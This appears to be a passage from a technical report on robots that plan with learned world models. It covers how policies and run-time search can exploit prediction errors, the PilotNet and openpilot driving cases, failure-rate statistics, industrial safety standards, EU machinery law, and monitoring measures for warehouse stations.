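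For real robots, Yu and colleagues suggest a smaller test. A team would run three to five policies of clearly different strength in the model and on the robot, and would also execute the action sequences that an optimiser scored highest in the model. The researchers admit that this is much weaker than a full search for exploits. Measuring even one gap between a policy's success rates in the model and on the robot takes many trials. For a policy that succeeds about half the time, estimating the real rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes nearly 100 attempts on the robot. The team would have to repeat these attempts whenever it trained a new policy against the model.

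## World models in factories and warehouses

By December 2026, several companies were selling or testing robots that choose their actions with a world model. Most of these robots predict video and actions together and carry out the first prediction, so they have no run-time selection step that could favor the model's errors. Others search among several candidates, and some companies use a world model to train or compare policies before release. No public report appears to trace an accident or a production loss in a factory or warehouse to model exploitation. In the closest documented case, from NVIDIA's work on self-driving cars in 2019, simulator scores rose while driving on real roads got worse.

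### Robots that act on the first prediction

Runway, a company better known for video generation, released Praxis-1, a world action model with 27 billion parameters, for anyone to download in November 2026. *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (Runway, 2026) names three partners that run the model on their own robots: Noble Machines on a legged humanoid, Standard Bots on a six-jointed industrial arm, and Ultra on a two-armed warehouse robot.

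The published results are far below what a production line needs. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that a Noble Machines robot cleared a messy pile of planks six times out of ten after half an hour of examples. If that means ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. On RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark from NVIDIA, Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 episodes. *Robotics startup develops universal industrial robot in under two years* (heise online) reports that Noble Machines has delivered its robot, Moby, to a first customer, but that delivery doesn't establish that Praxis-1 controls the robot.

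Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a smaller, 7-billion-parameter world action model that scored 42.9% on the same benchmark. It predicts 2.13 seconds of motion at a time. On a B200, a data-centre processor, one version takes about 0.05 seconds to compute each second of motion. It could therefore generate about 20 alternatives, one after another, while the robot carries out one. A customer could add a search over these alternatives with a software change, which would expose the system to a kind of error that its earlier tests had not covered.

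Rhoda AI's model predicts video, and the system then converts the video into actions, executes them and observes the result, repeating this every few hundred milliseconds. In The Robot Report's *Rhoda AI exits stealth with $450M to train robots from video* (2026), the company says its system processed components in a high-volume manufacturing evaluation in under two minutes per cycle, without human intervention. A buyer would also need to know how many cycles the evaluation included and how many parts were processed incorrectly.

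VPP2, a model from the Chinese humanoid maker Robot Era, also predicts how the scene will change and derives the actions from that prediction. It succeeded in 58.5% of attempts on real two-armed robots without further training, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo* (2026). The company's founder, Chen Jianyu, said in June that its robots were already working in logistics and that data from this work helps train its models, according to Liu Caiyi's *Robot Era founder backs world models as embodied AI race heats up* (2026). He said this four months before the VPP2 results, so these deployments don't show how well VPP2 works.

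The humanoid maker 1X plans to place 10,000 of its Neo robots in companies that one of its investors owns, according to *1X's home humanoid gets a factory job* (Mossalgue, 2025). The plan doesn't settle what software will choose the robots' actions.

This is consistent with Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, which finds that most industrial handling and assembly by autonomous robots remains in the laboratory. Commercial use is mostly limited to simple tasks in controlled settings, such as warehouse picking. The Polish company Nomagic, for example, runs a VLA policy in a live Swiss warehouse to handle unusual situations in which a robot would otherwise get stuck and call for help. In Fortune's *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (2026), the company says this roughly halved the interventions its robots cause. A buyer would learn more about Praxis-1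 or VPP2 from live operating figures like these than from a benchmark score.

### Search and selection in commercial systems

AgiBot, another Chinese robot maker, has published the clearest example of a search at run time. In *τ0-WM*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues describe two models built on the same video generator. One proposes actions, and the other predicts the result of a proposed action and how much progress it would make.

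The robot first generates four candidate chunks of 30 actions each. To rank them, the program adds noise to each candidate and measures how well the action model can remove it again. A candidate that the model restores accurately is typical of the behaviour it learned. If the best candidate scores above a threshold, the robot executes it. Otherwise the second model imagines the outcome of all four, and each receives the value

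*J* = max(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*₃₀),

where *r*ₜ is the predicted progress at step *t*. The imagined future with the highest *J* then guides the action model as it generates a new, refined chunk.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on two tasks, putting a tissue and a pen into a box, with 20 attempts each and no retries. The robot succeeded in 17 of 40 attempts without the procedure, 20 with the ranking alone and 24 with both stages. Chance would produce a difference of seven or more successes between the first and last conditions more than one time in ten, so the benefit is plausible but not certain.

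The design limits exploitation in three ways. The search considers only four candidates, so it has few chances to find an error. The candidates come from a policy trained on real behaviour, and the second model also learned from failed attempts, which received negative rewards. But scoring a chunk by its maximum progress over time is risky. Suppose that one chunk makes steady progress to 0.7, while a hallucinated grasp lifts another chunk's progress to 0.9 for a single step before it falls back to 0.2. The search would choose the second chunk. Scoring the progress at the end of the chunk would avoid this error.

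The robot also uses the second model only when its candidates look unusual, which may be when that model is least reliable. It then executes the refined chunk without simulating it first.

A company can also use a world model to select policies before release. Runway offers this as a service. Customers submit camera images and action sequences, and Runway's GWM-1 model simulates the results. *Introducing Praxis-1* (Runway, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and real results. With that correlation and the assumptions of the earlier example with 20 policies, about 90% of the winner's predicted lead would be real.

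That figure might not hold for Praxis-1. Runway built the policy on the same large-scale video pretraining as its general world models, so the policy and the simulator may share errors. If both have wrongly learned that a certain loose grip holds, the policy will use that grip and the simulation will show it working. A customer who fine-tunes Praxis-1 and compares versions in a Runway simulator should therefore recheck the correlation with real trials of those versions.

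World Labs, which acquired the simulation company SceniX in July 2026, uses simulation to train policies as well as test them. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (World Labs, 2026) describes reconstructing a real task as an interactive simulation, then varying the objects, clutter, physics, robot state and camera position. The company reports that policies trained only in these simulations ran for hours on real robots. The simulations combine generated scenes with robotics simulation, so they are not quite world models in the sense used so far, but a policy can still exploit their errors. The variation should make this harder, as a higher temperature did in Doom.

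NVIDIA supplies world models to other developers. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports that Cosmos 3 can generate rare or dangerous scenes, such as robot collisions, for training. A policy trained on generated collisions also learns any errors in how the model depicts them.

The table sorts the main systems by where an optimiser or a developer could select for the model's errors. It includes openpilot, a driver-assistance system and the best-documented product of this kind.

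| System | Where selection takes place | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Praxis-1 | None at run time | Three partners' robots; planks cleared 6 times in 10 |
| FLUX 3 Action | None at run time | 42.9% on a simulated benchmark |
| Rhoda AI | None described | One manufacturing evaluation |
| VPP2 | None described | 58.5% on real arms |
| τ0-WM | Search among four candidates | 24 of 40 attempts on real robots |
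| Runway's policy evaluation | Choice between finished policies | Correlation of 0.95 with real results |
| World Labs | Training and choice of policies | Hours of operation on real robots |
| openpilot | Training of the policy | 40,026 car trips |

### Two cases from driving

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a misleading simulator that NVIDIA's engineers used to test PilotNet, a neural network that steers a car from camera images. The simulator replayed recordings of human driving while the network steered. When the simulated car left the recorded path, the simulator warped the recorded image to show the view from the new position. The warping assumed that the world is flat, so it distorted lampposts and anything else that stands up from the road.

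For some time, performance in this simulator matched performance on the road. In mid-2019, after changes to the data and the network, the distance between failures in simulation kept rising while real driving became less stable. The engineers found the reason when networks trained only to stay in lane made perfect lane changes in simulation. Some recordings had accidentally included lane changes, and the networks had followed the human driver through them. They had learned to steer to minimise the simulator's distortion, which is smallest on the path the human drove and absent in real driving.

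The engineers optimised the network's simulator score themselves, rather than with an algorithm that targeted it directly, by keeping the changes that raised it. They compared their own work to gradient descent. A team faces the same danger when it tests many versions of a policy in a world model and keeps the best.

They then designed a test for the problem. A person drove the same road twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and the network steered in a simulation of each recording. Let *y*_L and *y*_R be the network's average distance from the centre in the two simulations, *ȳ* the mean of those two values, and *h*_L and *h*_R the human driver's distances, with left counted as positive. The score is

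½ |(*y*_L − *ȳ*)/*h*_L + (*y*_R − *ȳ*)/*h*_R| × 100%.

Suppose the human drove 0.4 metres to the left and then 0.4 metres to the right, while the network steered 0.3 metres to the left and then 0.1 metres to the right. Then *ȳ* is 0.1 and the score is 50%, because the network moved half as far between the two positions as the human did. A network that always keeps 0.1 metres to the left scores 0%, because the test ignores a constant bias. Networks that imitated the human path often scored above 50%. When the engineers trained them to follow lane centres that people had marked, the score fell below 5% and the cars drove very well on real roads.

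The PilotNet simulator warped images by a fixed rule rather than using a learned world model. Comma.ai, which develops openpilot, has used both kinds of simulator. The company's paper *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that redraws recorded images from a new position using estimated depth, and another that generates images with a world model trained on up to 400,000 one-minute recordings.

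The redrawn images contain distortions that grow with the distance from the recorded path. A policy can read its displacement from the distortions and infer the correction that training expects. To discourage this, Goff and colleagues limited the information that the image-processing network can pass on to about 700 bits. They added random noise to its outputs during training. An output whose signal is *S* times as strong as the noise can carry at most

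½ log₂(1 + *S*)

bits, which is 1 bit if *S* is 3. With so little capacity, the network has to keep what matters most for driving, and faint distortions are more likely to get lost.

Goff and colleagues report this kind of cheating for the redrawing simulator but not for the world model. Their training method is also less likely than reinforcement learning to teach a policy to exploit the world model. The policy drives in the generated video but earns no reward there, so it has no predicted score to inflate. Instead, it learns to imitate a path back to good driving. The world model, which is given the end of the recording, calculates this path as a second output. Errors in the video or the path can still teach the policy something false. In one test, the generated car moved sideways less than commanded, so the video understated how far it was from the centre of the lane.

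The results support testing policies in a simulator whose flaws differ from those of the training simulator. A policy trained only on recordings predicted human paths best, with an average error of 0.361, compared with 0.394 for the policy trained in the world model. But in MetaDrive, a separate conventional simulator, the policy trained on recordings returned to the lane centre in 5 of 24 scenarios, while the one trained in the world model did so in all 24.

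Comma.ai then released both simulator-trained policies to a group of 500 users. Over about two months, the policy trained in the world model was used on 40,026 trips and steered for 52% of the distance, compared with 48% for the other. This shows that a policy trained in a world model can work in a product. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the share of distance measures how much people use the system, and because a driver has to supervise it throughout, while few warehouse robots have a person watching every movement.

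### How many failures a station can afford

A robot that picks one item every 15 seconds, day and night, makes 5,760 picks a day. At a 99% success rate, it fails about 58 times a day. If a person needs two minutes to deal with each failure, one station requires nearly two hours of work a day. At 99.9% the robot fails about six times a day, and at 99.99% about four times a week.

If failures are independent and a second attempt also succeeds 99% of the time, fewer than one item a day needs a person after a retry. But a hallucination in the world model causes systematic failures, so retrying may not help. If the policy has learned a grip that never holds on 1% of the items, the second attempt will fail too, and all 58 items will still need a person.

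The number of trials in most laboratory tests is too small to detect failure rates like these. If a robot fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A run without failures gives 95% confidence that the rate is below *p* if this chance is at most 5%, which requires

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

Thirty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. A policy that fails once in 100 attempts has a 74% chance of passing such a test. Showing that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure.

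A production station can make 3,000 picks in twelve and a half hours, faster than a laboratory where someone resets the scene by hand. However, the formula assumes that the test picks resemble later ones, so 3,000 picks of cardboard boxes are little evidence of how well the station will pick shrink-wrapped bottles.

Repeated testing also weakens the result. A policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 picks without a failure. If a team tests ten such policies, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The team then needs a fresh test of the winner, just as it would after choosing a policy in a world model.

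### What conventional safety functions stop

Industrial robots normally protect people through safety functions that are separate from the policy. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, calls for functions that limit or stop the robot whatever its main program commands. These include an emergency stop, limits on speed and position, and a minimum distance from people. The standard also limits the force and pressure of contact where people and robots touch.

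The minimum distance depends on how fast the robot can stop. In simplified form it is

*v*_h(*t*_r + *t*_s) + *v*_r *t*_r + *b* + *c*,

where *v*_h and *v*_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, *t*_r is the time the system takes to react, *t*_s the time the robot takes to stop, *b* its braking distance and *c* a margin for measurement error. With a person walking at 1.6 metres a second, a robot moving at 1 metre a second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, a braking distance of 0.15 metres and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot has to begin stopping when the person is 1.09 metres away. None of these quantities comes from the world model, so a hallucination can't change them.

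These safety functions monitor the robot and the people near it, but usually not whether the task is going well. If the policy opens the gripper too early because the world model predicted a stable placement, the load may fall while the arm stays within every limit. Gripper designers have to ensure that a power failure doesn't release a dangerous load, but a gripper that opens on command is working normally. The safety functions also won't detect the error if the robot puts a cracked part in the box for good parts and records it as good.

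Contact limits can also fail to cover the objects a general-purpose policy handles. An integrator may have measured safe contact forces with a cardboard box in the gripper. If the policy picks up a sheet of metal instead, its sharp edge can cut someone at the same force. ISO 10218 requires a risk assessment of the whole application, including the tools and workpieces, but these are harder to list in advance when the policy accepts any written instruction.

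Stopping can be dangerous for legged robots. An arm bolted to the floor can lock its joints, but a humanoid that loses power may fall with its load. NVIDIA describes Moby as a robot for factories, foundries and construction sites, where people often work close by.

A learned filter like those in the section on runtime filters could help with dropped loads, but it can't easily replace a conventional safety function. Designers often have to meet performance level d of the standard ISO 13849-1, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A station that makes 240 picks an hour and fails once in 1,000 has 0.24 failures an hour. Even if only one in 1,000 of those failures endangered someone, the rate would be 240 times too high. Testing alone couldn't prove a learned filter good enough either, because that would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about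 340 years on one robot.

### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It treats machine learning most strictly where it performs a safety function. Its list of high-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers can't certify these products themselves, even if they follow all the relevant standards, and must have an independent body assess them.

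Whether this rule applies depends on what the model is used for. A robot that plans with a world model inside a fenced cell has no learned safety function if conventional hardware stops it when someone opens the gate. If the maker removes the fence and relies on a learned filter to keep the arm away from people, the filter becomes a safety function. It is less clear whether a network with weights fixed after delivery counts as self-evolving, and a manufacturer should settle this with an assessment body early.

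Other requirements apply to autonomous machines more broadly. The control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. Where software makes safety decisions, the machine must be able to record data about them, and the manufacturer must ensure the records last for one year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The rule about the defined task is hard to reconcile with a policy sold for its ability to follow any instruction, so the manufacturer will have to state limits and enforce them outside the policy.

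The law also covers later changes, including purely digital ones. Someone who modifies a machine in a way its manufacturer didn't plan can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard that calls for new protective devices. A warehouse that downloads open weights such as Praxis-1, fine-tunes them and installs them on an existing robot could therefore become responsible for the robot's safety. The Commission has proposed changes to both this regulation and the separate AI Act since 2025, so companies need to check the current text of each.

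Neither the standard nor the regulation requires a robot to pick the right item. A company has to use its own testing and contracts to deal with most of the failures that model exploitation could cause, such as damaged goods and false records.

### Measures for a working station

The safest starting point is a policy that acts without a search. If the robot fails because its first proposal is often poor, a small search may help, as it seemed to in AgiBot's trials with four candidates. A larger search needs separate evidence, since doubling CEM's iterations lowered success in Tian and colleagues' tests on Wall. Before extending a search, the team can use unbreakable dummy goods to measure its adversarial rate, or how often it discards a working plan.

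Short predictions limit how far errors can build up, and frequent observation lets the robot correct them. Rhoda's system takes a new observation every few hundred milliseconds. But observing a drop doesn't undo it, so the station should also check the grip before any step it can't reverse. For example, it could lift each item two centimetres above the bin and weigh it. If this takes half a second, the station makes about 186 fewer picks a day. At a success rate of 99%, a half-second check that prevents half the failures saves time overall if each failure takes up more than about 100 seconds of the station's time.

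The check should come from a sensor that was not used in training, such as a scale, a pressure gauge in a suction gripper or a barcode scanner at the next station. Suppose the robot's own image classifier mistakes 20% of failures for successes. The station would then record about 12 of 58 daily failures as successes. Adding a scale that independently misses 5% of failures would reduce that number to fewer than one a day. A second camera model trained on the same recordings might miss the same failures as the first and help very little.

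Wrong records do more damage if the company trains on its deployment data, as Robot Era does. Twelve false successes among about 5,700 real ones are only 0.2% of the data, but they may all show the same failing grip. The next world model would then learn that the grip works. The PilotNet engineers found that even a few wrong labels had a disproportionate effect on driving, and they traced jittery steering to such labels.

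Logs of predicted and observed outcomes can reveal exploitation before it becomes costly. For each pick, the station stores the action, the predicted result and the result measured by the sensor. If the model predicts a success rate of 99.5% and the robot achieves 99%, the log will show about 58 failures in a day instead of the expected 29, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company should also compare the figures by item and type of grip, because an average over all picks can hide exploitation.

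Some robots don't generate the predictions that such a log needs. A robot running τ0-WM, for example, can save time by producing actions without video. The company can generate the missing predictions afterwards for a sample of picks. If the robot uses a search, the log should also include the rejected candidates, so that engineers can check whether the search tends to choose candidates that the model overrates.

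Every update to the policy, the world model or the search requires a new test. In 2019, routine adjustments to the data, the sampling and the network misled the PilotNet team, which found the problem only by driving on real roads. Fine-tuning also changes the policy, so Runway's results with Praxis-1 don't apply to a customer's version. The company can first run a new version at one station, with sturdy goods and a person nearby, while the other stations keep the old one.

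Frequent updates make this testing time-consuming. With a target of fewer than one failure in 1,000 picks, each new version needs at least 12.5 hours of supervised picking. If a company retrains once a week, a station that works around the clock spends about 7% of its time on these tests. If it retrains every day, the tests take up more than half the station's time.
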